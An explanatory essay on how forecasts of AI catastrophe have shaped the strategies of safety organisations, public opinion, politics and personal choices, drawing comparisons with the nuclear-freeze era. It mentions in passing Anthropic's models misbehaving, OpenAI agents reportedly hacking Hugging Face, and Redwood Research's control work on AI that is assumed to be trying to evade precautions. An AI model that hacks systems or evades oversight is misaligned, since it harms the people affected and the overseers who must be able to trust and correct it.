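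The warnings of the time were as grim as any since 1946. Helen Caldicott, a pediatrician, toured the country describing what a nuclear bomb would do to each city where she spoke. In his bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), Jonathan Schell argued that a nuclear war could end the human species. But official reassurance may have frightened people as much. Thomas K. Jones, a Pentagon official, told the journalist Robert Scheer that with enough shovels, all Americans would survive a nuclear war by digging holes and covering them with doors and dirt.

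On June 12, 1982, between 750,000 and a million people gathered in New York to demand a nuclear freeze and an end to the arms race. That November, nine states voted on freeze proposals and eight approved them. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected it. Reagan never accepted a freeze, and the movement shrank after he won 49 states in the 1984 election.

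This is better evidence that alarmed people can still take mass action than that alarm causes them to. Forsberg offered people something to do while Schell and Caldicott were frightening them, and the protests came after years of worsening relations between the superpowers. Even a million marchers were less than half a percent of Americans, so the rally does not contradict Fiske's conclusion about the typical citizen. But it shows that a small minority can put an issue on ballots and before Congress.

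The movement's achievements are harder to judge. In 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles. In 1991, their countries signed START, which cut long-range weapons. The Bulletin's history of the Clock credits the two leaders with achieving the 1987 treaty, but says that Western European opposition to American missiles inspired it. The historian Lawrence Wittner goes further in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), arguing that protest around the world repeatedly pushed governments into restraint they would not otherwise have shown. John Lewis Gaddis, a leading historian of the Cold War, argued in the Bulletin in 1989 that Reagan's toughness had worked.

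The order of events gives some support to both sides. In October 1981, hundreds of thousands of people marched in European cities against new American missiles. The next month, Reagan offered to cancel the missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Some of his advisers liked the offer because it would please the public and they expected Moscow to refuse. It did, and the missiles arrived in late 1983 despite the protests. Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 with a failing economy and new ideas about security, eventually agreed to nearly what Reagan had proposed.

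So the protesters probably helped to get the offer made, but they failed to stop the deployment that Gaddis's side thinks brought the Soviet Union back to the table. Similarly, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf found in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that the freeze movement pressured the Reagan administration to begin talks on long-range weapons, which is a smaller achievement than causing the treaties. Without Gorbachev, the talks might have gone on for years and produced nothing.

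## How do forecasts change what safety researchers and funders work on?

Most Americans who feared nuclear war carried on as before. AI safety organizations respond to forecasts more readily because their staff think in probabilities and work on the danger for a living. Several have changed direction and named a forecast as a reason. The forecast that mattered was usually a date, or a judgment about which kind of work could still help, rather than p(doom).

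### MIRI turns to politics

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. By the end of 2020, Nate Soares was writing that its latest research push had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

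MIRI settled on policy and public communication in 2023. According to its strategy update, it had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, but somewhat more hopeful that governments would step in, after officials and the public took warnings of extinction more seriously than its staff expected. Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, had attended a US Senate forum that Senator Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of looked worse.

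MIRI started its campaign after the outlook had become, in Bourgon's words, "a little less bleak". Yudkowsky had already declared the situation close to hopeless in "Death With Dignity" in 2022, and MIRI did not start a campaign then, so a high p(doom) can't explain the timing. The estimate that had changed most was how much good it would do to talk to governments, compared with doing more research.

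The expected arrival date of AGI also mattered. Most of MIRI's researchers took part in a poll in the fall of 2023, and their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. That left little time to solve a problem on which they thought the whole field had made little progress.

MIRI (2024) put the forecast more bluntly in an end-of-year update, calling an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" without an international effort by governments to suspend frontier AI research. The update presents MIRI's new focus as a result of this belief. Because the forecast is conditional on there being no such effort, it gives staff a goal. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) states that goal as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

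MIRI took a financial risk by acting on its forecast. It had $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years, and didn't know how many of its alignment research donors would also fund a campaign. It thought the new plan might be easier to fund, since the argument for it was simpler. Still, an organization that only wanted to please its existing donors would probably have stuck to research.

Some people who shared MIRI's fears disagreed with its plan. One dissenter wrote, in a note attached to the strategy update, that MIRI was better at research than at politics and could achieve more in the next few years by influencing decision-makers at AI companies than by hoping for regulation. A commenter predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

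By December 2024, MIRI had a communications team and a team studying how governments could control AI, and was doing much less alignment research than before. In 2025 its governance researchers published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### The Future Fund's prize

In September 2022, the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered to pay anyone who could significantly change its probability estimates about AI. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, said that better estimates could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars in giving. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* listed his estimates and the levels at which the fund would significantly change its thinking.

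| Question | Beckstead's estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, will loss of control over it cause an existential catastrophe? | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| Will AGI arrive by January 1, 2043? | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Will AGI arrive by January 1, 2100? | 60% | 30% | None |

An analysis that moved one of these estimates to a threshold would earn $500,000. Moving either of the first two below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. A panel of superforecasters would check the judging, because entrants might doubt that people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake.

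The thresholds for catastrophe are reasonable if safety work adds to the log-odds of success. In that model, lowering the estimated risk from 15% to 7% makes a typical project about half as valuable, and raising it to 35% makes the project almost 1.8 times as valuable. Either change would be a good reason to reconsider a budget.

But the contest covered only how big the danger was and when it would come. One commenter said it would probably be easier to change Beckstead's mind about how much money it would take to solve alignment. If it cost ten times what he thought, each dollar would achieve about a tenth as much, roughly as if the risk were 1.5% instead of 15%. The contest offered no prize for showing this, or for showing that the fund was right about the risk but was paying for the wrong kind of work, although Beckstead had named the latter as a mistake the fund might be making.

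The experiment, the Future Fund's attempt to guard against being wrong about AI, ended before anyone could judge it. FTX, which paid for the fund's grants, filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and the grants stopped. The fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes. Writers had already entered essays, including one by Katja Grace on the weaknesses in the usual case for AI risk.

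### Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours

Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is one of the largest funders of AI safety. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then one of its leaders, gave at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. By that he meant AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He used the estimate to argue for making AI risk a major priority. Because the stakes were high and very few other funders were interested, he could argue this without thinking that transformative AI was likely to arrive so soon or to end in catastrophe.

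Open Philanthropy then paid people to examine such beliefs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes joining a team for this purpose in 2019 and recalls a summary of what it was investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The funder had made AI a priority three years earlier, so the team's reports can't explain that choice, though they may have affected how much money followed. Open Philanthropy (2023) also ran a smaller successor to the Future Fund's contest and awarded $225,000 to six entries. It doesn't appear to have said that any of these entries changed a grant.

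A clearer example comes from the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Forecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament expected AI systems to reach near-perfect scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, which would make those benchmarks useless for tracking progress. They also thought benchmark results would do little to settle their disagreements about AI's impact. Coefficient Giving later invited proposals for better benchmarks and told FRI that the tournament had contributed to the decision. FRI has an interest in showing that forecasts are useful, but the funder's public invitation also cites the tournament. People usually quote the tournament for its extinction estimates, but its forecasts of benchmark scores are the ones FRI can link to a particular funding decision.

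80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, announced early in 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It had already ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. Its main reason for the change was that it now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It wanted to help people influence the technology before the laws and habits around it became hard to change.

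A career adviser's forecasting error can affect far more people than an individual researcher's. If AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, an adviser who expected it sooner may have persuaded thousands of readers to rush their careers when they shouldn't have.

### Why the date matters

In "The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk" (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord explained why an hour of work can be worth more in one year than in another. Work done shortly before a danger arrives is better aimed, because people can see what the danger looks like. But other work is more valuable early. People who learn a skill early can use it for longer, and researchers recruited early have more years to work. New fields and laws are also easier to steer than old ones. Some research has to start early because each step depends on the one before, so hiring more people at the end won't speed it up much.

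Suppose a graduate can start safety research now and produce one unit of useful work a year, or train for three years and then produce two units a year. Her work counts only if she does it before AGI arrives. If AGI arrives in four years, starting now yields four units and training first yields two. If it arrives in 12 years, starting now yields 12 units and training first yields 18. The two choices are equal at six years. Safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median date of 2033 for AGI, about seven years away, which is so close to the six-year point that the example barely helps their students choose.

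She doesn't know the date. If four years and 12 years seem equally likely, training is still better, with an average of ten units against eight for starting now. Starting now is better only if she is more than 75% confident of the earlier date. People who hear that AGI might arrive in four years can easily forget that the date is uncertain and plan as though it will.

The calculation assumes that a unit of work is equally useful whenever AGI arrives. If AGI comes soon, each unit might do more good because fewer people will have worked on safety. At even odds, work would have to be three times as valuable in the four-year case before she should skip the training. But an early arrival might leave too little time for her work to make a difference. She should then plan for the later date, even if she thinks it less likely.

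The same reasoning applies to choosing between research and institution-building. A new university department might take ten years to produce many good researchers, so a funder who expects AGI in five would rather hire existing researchers. But if every funder reasons this way and AGI takes twenty years, the field will reach the dangerous period with too few trained people.

### Interpretability on a shorter schedule

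Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, now prefers research that could help safety work immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes this as a change from a long-term effort to understand the networks fully. Lindsey puts first the problems Anthropic already has, rather than a forecast that AGI is very near. Anthropic's models have misbehaved, and investigators need to know why. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch less by reading what a model writes.

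Short timelines may well have influenced the decision, but the case for it doesn't depend on them. A team could accept those reasons and still expect AGI to take 20 years. Lindsey also reports that it has proved difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and a team may drop a slow project because it is going badly, however far away the team thinks AGI is.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. Its paper *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends working directly on problems that must be solved for AGI to go well, and testing progress on tasks with measurable results. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, had come to doubt that anyone would fully reverse-engineer such complicated models, but thought partial understanding was very likely to be fairly useful.

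*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of finding a network's actual mechanism. It argues that researchers are still making plenty of progress, and that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is going on. That argument is stronger if there are 20 years left than if there are three. But even with three years left, a few people might sensibly continue, in case AI speeds up the research or the forecast is wrong.

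### Which future should people plan for?

People who expect advanced AI to arrive at the same time may still prepare for different outcomes. In 2023 Karnofsky published "Success without dignity", a reply to Yudkowsky's pessimism. He argued that humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on the problem gain no more influence and make no surprising discoveries. Aligning AI systems of roughly human ability might be easy or very hard, and nobody knows which. If it's easy, people could then use those systems to help with harder problems. He insisted that this was no reason to relax, because he thought the outcome could go many ways and that extra effort is most valuable in that situation.

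Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment is either manageable or far beyond present methods. Better testing at AI companies would help only if alignment is manageable, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 84%. A campaign for a treaty would help only if alignment is far beyond present methods, raising the chance from 2% to 5%. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely should choose the testing, which adds 2 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, compared with 1.5 for the campaign. Someone who is 90% sure that alignment is far beyond present methods should choose the campaign, which adds 2.7 points, compared with 0.4 for the testing.

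The better choice changes at 57%, so people who disagree only slightly about how hard alignment is can choose different jobs. They may also think each other's work is nearly useless, even though each chose sensibly given their beliefs. In practice the difference is smaller, because a treaty would also provide more time if alignment were manageable.

Karnofsky's approach doesn't require the many optimistic assumptions that Yudkowsky warned against. A researcher can work on a project that helps only if alignment is manageable while remembering that it may not be. But this takes some discipline, because after five years on such a project, the researcher may want to believe that alignment is manageable.

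People can also combine pessimism about one thing with optimism about another. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, design precautions for an AI that they assume is actively trying to get around them. This is pessimistic about alignment, but the precautions can work only if the AI isn't yet clever enough to defeat them. In "Ten people on the inside" (2025), Redwood's Buck Shlegeris asks what about ten concerned employees could achieve, with a small budget and little cooperation, at a company that is in a hurry and cares little about the danger. A plan for those ten would be useful at almost any p(doom), since it doesn't depend on a government or a chief executive changing their mind.

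### What safety leaders would fund

The 59 safety leaders in the February 2026 survey also rated whether their community should direct more or fewer resources to different areas, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). On average, they wanted slightly fewer resources to go to preventing AI from taking over (−0.14), although their median risk estimate was 25%.

They most wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. This work scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 chose "more" or "much more". They also chose up to three fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, and campaigns aimed at companies were chosen most often. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14.

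They may still have been worried about misaligned AI. The question was about where the next dollar should go, and some respondents said they had favored whatever was most neglected. The largest danger can still have more people working on it, relative to its size, than a smaller one does. A p(doom) doesn't include how many people are working on the danger, so a funder can't use it alone to decide where to send the next grant.

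Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly toward less. Perhaps people with short timelines think there will be no time to fix a misaligned system. Respondents with shorter timelines also tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, though the correlation between expected year and risk was weak (−0.25). The survey can't separate the effect of the expected date from the effect of the perceived risk.

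The averages are less reliable than they look. One summit attendee pointed out that the organizers' reading list included several widely read memos, some by prominent people, that urged more attention to human power grabs. The organizers replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, and that many would already have thought about the questions. It was also unclear whether the total budget was fixed. A respondent who assumed it was had to mark something down to mark anything up, while one who imagined a larger budget could vote for everything. That confusion could easily produce a score as close to zero as −0.14.

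### Who enters the field

AI safety leaders give much higher estimates of the probability of catastrophe than AI researchers in general. High estimates surely lead some people to work on safety, but the difference could also have other causes.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 computer science graduates, 100 have a p(doom) above 50%. Twenty of those 100 go into AI safety, as do nine of the other 900. People with a p(doom) above 50% therefore make up 69% of the 29 who enter the field, compared with 10% of the graduates.

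Suppose a frightening report persuades another 100 graduates that doom is more likely than not. If the belief is what draws people in, about 20 of them will join. But the original 20 may have joined because they spent their teenage years on LessWrong, where they picked up a high p(doom) and friends who worked on AI safety. The new believers have no such friends, so perhaps only one or two will join.

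Working in AI safety can also change a person's forecast. A programmer might join a safety organization because the job pays well and the problems are interesting, then raise their estimate of the risk after a year of working with worried colleagues. They may have learned something from those colleagues, or they may just have wanted to fit in. Either way, they didn't enter the field because of the forecast. People who come to think the danger is small also have a reason to leave, and their departures raise the average estimate among those who remain, even if nobody else changes their mind.

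Changes in a single organization's plans are therefore better evidence than comparisons between people inside and outside the field. They are still imperfect evidence, because organizations hire new staff and may cite a forecast to justify a decision they have already made. MIRI's first change of direction is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky began working on superintelligence because he expected it to be good, and stopped trying to hasten it when he decided it might not be.

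## What have the public and policymakers done after AI doom forecasts?

Unlike AI safety researchers, most people who hear that AI might kill everyone can't act on the forecast at work. Pollsters have asked them what they think about it far more often than anyone has checked what they do in response.

### Studies of AI messages

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then spent about 50 minutes answering questions from the audience and from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and matched both sets of answers for 89 of the roughly 180 people who came. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

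The change in the median overstates how much the evening persuaded people. The mean rose by only 6 percentage points, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same band both times. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher estimate afterward, and two gave a lower one. The newcomers had started with about the same estimates as everyone else, so having more room to move doesn't explain the difference. They also gained the most confidence in their answers, though the event was only an hour with one speaker.

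The audience was self-selected, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced.

The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, so the talk doesn't seem to have convinced people that trying to reduce the risk was hopeless. But Kestin and Soares asked about the risk if AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded", which leaves open the possibility that someone will impede them. It is also easy to agree that something should be a priority, and they didn't ask whether anyone planned to act.

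In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe didn't make people less worried about immediate harms, which still worried them much more than catastrophe did. These experiments have a similar limit because they measured concern, and a person can be concerned about two things but have time to act on only one.

No one seems to have published a trial that tested whether seeing a forecast of AI doom makes people feel hopeless, give money or write to a politician. The climate experiments are still the best guide to these effects.

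### Expecting extinction and voting on something else

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters, run between May 29 and June 3. The poll found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI as a top issue.

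That leaves about 2% who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. So roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction ranked AI that high, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else, a difference that rounding alone could produce. Expecting AI to kill everyone apparently made people hardly any more likely to treat it as a leading issue, and most people who ranked it that high must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

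Fatalism could explain this. A voter who thinks extinction is likely and that no government can prevent it has no reason to let it affect their vote. In its *Youth poll* (2026), Axios describes young Americans as fatalistic about AI, but it is interpreting answers about matters such as lost jobs. If fatalism were common, we would expect many people to think regulation pointless, and few seem to. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) gave 1,007 likely voters a choice between mandatory standards for AI and no regulation, and only 8% chose no regulation. The institute campaigns for AI rules, but other pollsters have also found large majorities for them. Still, people can support a law they expect to fail, and none of these polls asked whether they thought the outcome could be changed, so the polls can't settle whether fatalism is the explanation.

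People may also not fully believe their own answers. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The Argument's figure, about seven months later, was half that. The two polls differed in wording and sample, but people who really expected the end of the world shouldn't give such different answers. In the same YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, but this is weak evidence of disbelief, because one person who gives up a chatbot makes nobody safer, and a sincere believer can go on using it.

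Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. The magazine's poll offers some support for this. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are the most exposed to AI.

Other voters may believe the danger is real but have more urgent problems. The Argument's 6% is low partly because each voter could name only two issues. In an October AP-NORC poll that let people name more issues, 35% counted AI among the most important for their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). That poll followed a month of alarming news about AI, so the format doesn't explain the whole difference. But more people named the economy (85%) and the war with Iran (64%). *The Issues Voters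 Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war also led Gallup's list.

A person who expects extinction in 2060 but can't pay this month's rent can reasonably vote on housing costs. A voter who cares about AI but sees no difference between the candidates on it can also reasonably vote on other issues. Urgent problems and weakly held beliefs probably explain most of the gap between people's concern about AI and their votes, and both fit the tiny difference between voters who expected extinction and those who didn't. Fatalism may explain some of the gap, but nobody has measured how much.

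### Coxon's post and Hubinger's number

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and posted his reasons on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backed him publicly. Axios quotes Hubinger as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this within a decade at over 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Two more Anthropic safety researchers supported Coxon's account.

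Axios' *The AI twilight zone* reports that the post got 142 million views on X in about a day and a half. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with earlier warnings from people leaving AI companies. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. One user can view a post several times, but Coxon's warning clearly reached far more people than either of the others.

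American politicians reacted within two days. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said AI companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen, also a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and testing. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders prepared a briefing for his colleagues. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

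Many of the politicians were asking for things they already wanted. Lieu had proposed his kill switch before, and Sanders had already called for a ban on superintelligence and a halt to new data centers. Paul Boyer argued that fear of the atomic bomb could end up serving other people's goals, and politicians can likewise use a frightening AI forecast to argue for policies they had already proposed.

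Senator Ted Cruz is the best evidence that a forecast can change someone's view. Cruz, a Republican and one of Washington's loudest supporters of racing China on AI, called the risk "scary as hell" and said guardrails were needed, but that didn't commit him to any particular rule.

### Did public opinion change?

It's hard to tell what people have done after AI doom forecasts, because pollsters rarely asked the same question before and after. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of more than 2,000 adults saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Of those polled, 17% were "almost certain" of this, and Landymore calls them fatalistic. But someone can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity and still think that people can stop it. In the same poll, 48% agreed that AI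 was now advanced enough to justify pausing its development.

Most Americans had told YouGov almost a year earlier that AI would probably destroy humanity, so those figures may not be the result of a shock. The comparisons below are more useful, though only the first two rows come from one pollster asking about the same thing just months apart.

| Answer | Before Coxon's post | Later |
|---|---|---|
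| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| Oppose an AI data center in their community (Quinnipiac University) | 65%, March 2026 | 72%, September 2026 |
| AI is developing too fast (YouGov, then AP-NORC) | 71%, May 2026 | 64%, October 2026 |
| Liberals concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 |
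| Conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 |

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that 55% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. When Quinnipiac asked again in late September, after two weeks of headlines about extinction, the figure hadn't risen. This suggests that the warnings didn't make people think worse of AI in general, but it doesn't show that people ignored them, because someone can fear extinction without expecting AI to harm their daily life.

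The share of people who said AI was developing too fast was also lower after the post. YouGov (2026) had found 71% in May, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports 64% from AP-NORC in October. Pollsters use different samples and wording, so the lower figure doesn't show that the post reassured people, but there is no sign of a large increase.

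YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a bigger change, but over three years. In 2023, conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals. Since then, liberals have become much more worried and conservatives haven't. It's unclear how much of the change came in September. A partisan divide could make action harder, because voters may start to judge the danger by which party talks about it. The divide is only partial so far, though. In the Politico poll, 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity.

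Support for strict rules was also high before the post. Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely voters on a bill to pause advanced AI development temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the bill, including 63% of Republicans. Data for Progress published the results the day after Coxon resigned, so most respondents must have answered earlier.

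Support for a ban on more powerful AI depends heavily on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 63% preferred a ban to no regulation, and 17% preferred no regulation. But when the alternative was mandatory standards, 66% chose standards and 21% chose the ban. Most people still seemed to want something short of a ban after the September warnings. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, and 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

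Actions would be better evidence than the opinions recorded in polls, but no published figures seem to compare donations to AI safety groups, applications for jobs in the field or attendance at protests before and after September 8. If those numbers had doubled, the 142 million views would look like the start of a movement, but if they had stayed flat, the audience would look more like that of *The Day After*, which about 100 million Americans watched without changing their minds much about policy.

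### Why did this warning spread?

Coxon was a junior employee, and better-known people had already made most of the same points. Hinton, who was far more eminent, had left Google in 2023 to warn about AI.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that Americans were already angry at AI companies, mostly over data centers. In early 2026, opinion on data centers went from an even three-way split to majority opposition. In the first quarter, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. By September, 77% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll were worried about higher electricity rates. Many were also worried about work, and Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

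People who are angry about an electricity bill may be readier to believe the worst of the company behind it, even if they don't believe in extinction. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That distrust could also have made people doubt the warning, since Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public and some commentators called Hubinger's post fear marketing. But only 26% of people in the Politico poll thought AI leaders' extinction warnings were a marketing stunt. Coxon may have seemed more believable than an executive because he was giving up his job.

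Anger over data centers can't explain the numbers by itself, though. Sharma resigned in February 2026, just as opinion was turning against data centers, and his post drew fewer views than Leike's had in 2024. The comparison isn't exact, because the count for Sharma covers only two days and Leike was more senior. But if that anger were the main cause, we would expect Sharma's post to have drawn more views than Leike's.

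Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives more weight to what AI had done over the summer. OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and an OpenAI system had made a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics. Lambert suggests these events made people more receptive to warnings than they had been before. He also points to publicity, since Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert doesn't think this was a conspiracy, because nobody involved seems to have expected the post to spread so far.

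Repetition may also have enlarged Coxon's audience. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more people repeat it. Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right. Cascades also depend partly on luck. An early post can reach millions if a few people with large followings happen to notice it, while an almost identical post disappears.

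However, the polls don't clearly show the large rise in belief after September 8 that we would expect if a cascade had changed people's minds. Most Americans had already told pollsters they saw a serious danger. The post seems mainly to have made them and their representatives pay attention to that danger at the same time. A cascade of attention could fade quickly without anybody changing their mind about the risk.

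Hubinger's support was also new, because none of the earlier resignations had prompted a senior safety researcher still at the company to agree publicly and give a number. Axios thinks this made the warning "vastly more explosive", which is plausible because a company can more easily dismiss a warning from a departing employee than one from the person in charge of its alignment research. But all these events happened within a few months of one another, several in the same week, and with only one episode of this size, we can't tell how much each contributed.

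Lambert thinks the episode did harm. He considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing but takes AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seriously. He fears that people who want to speed up AI will now dismiss every safety concern as "doomer" delusion. That may be happening among AI developers, but there is little sign of it among the public. In late September, 52% of Americans were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. And 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. A month of talk about extinction hadn't stopped people from worrying about ordinary misuse, which is broadly consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

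### What had happened by December

On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea. The timing suggests that Coxon and Hubinger had some influence, but in July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, had already signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI.

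Amodei set out the details two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Although his own staff had warned of extinction, he asked for much less than the ban that 68% of likely voters had supported in the Data for Progress poll. But his plan is close to the standards that most people prefer when pollsters offer a choice between standards and a ban.

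David Sacks, who had declared the doomers wrong in August 2025, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes companies shaping regulation to serve themselves, for example through rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. That suspicion is reasonable when a chief executive drafts the rules for his own industry, but the waiting period would most restrict whichever company had the strongest model, and in November that was arguably Anthropic. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the company's newest model had set a record on an index of AI capabilities and beaten the earlier trend. The record also shows that the calls for a slowdown had not yet produced a visible one, although Anthropic may have started building the model before September.

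In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill that Data for Progress had asked voters about. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It had not become law by early December. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, published by the magazine Reason in November, objects that the bill's definitions are broad enough to cover existing systems. That month Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Sanders kept pressing for the full ban, and in early December he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency".

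## Should an expected AI catastrophe change how people plan their own lives?

Nate Soares does not put money into a 401(k), a US workplace retirement account. He says in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, that he doesn't expect the world to be around by the time he would need the money. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives a slightly different reason. He expects everything to be automated by the time he could draw on retirement savings, "if we're around."

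A single voter can do very little about extinction, but anyone who expects it can stop saving, leave university or decide against having a child. They will have to live with the consequences of that decision if the forecast is wrong.

### What people say they have done

Landymore's *AGI In the Sky* quotes Alice Blair, who left MIT because she feared she "might not be alive to graduate." She now works with the Center for AI Safety, according to Briefly's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard alumnus, worried about automation instead. He argued that if AI is going to take over your career by the end of the decade, each year in college takes a year from an already short career.

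Tobes's essay *No one in my org puts money in their pension* gives another example in its title, though Tobes warns that the essay's stories come from a so-so memory.

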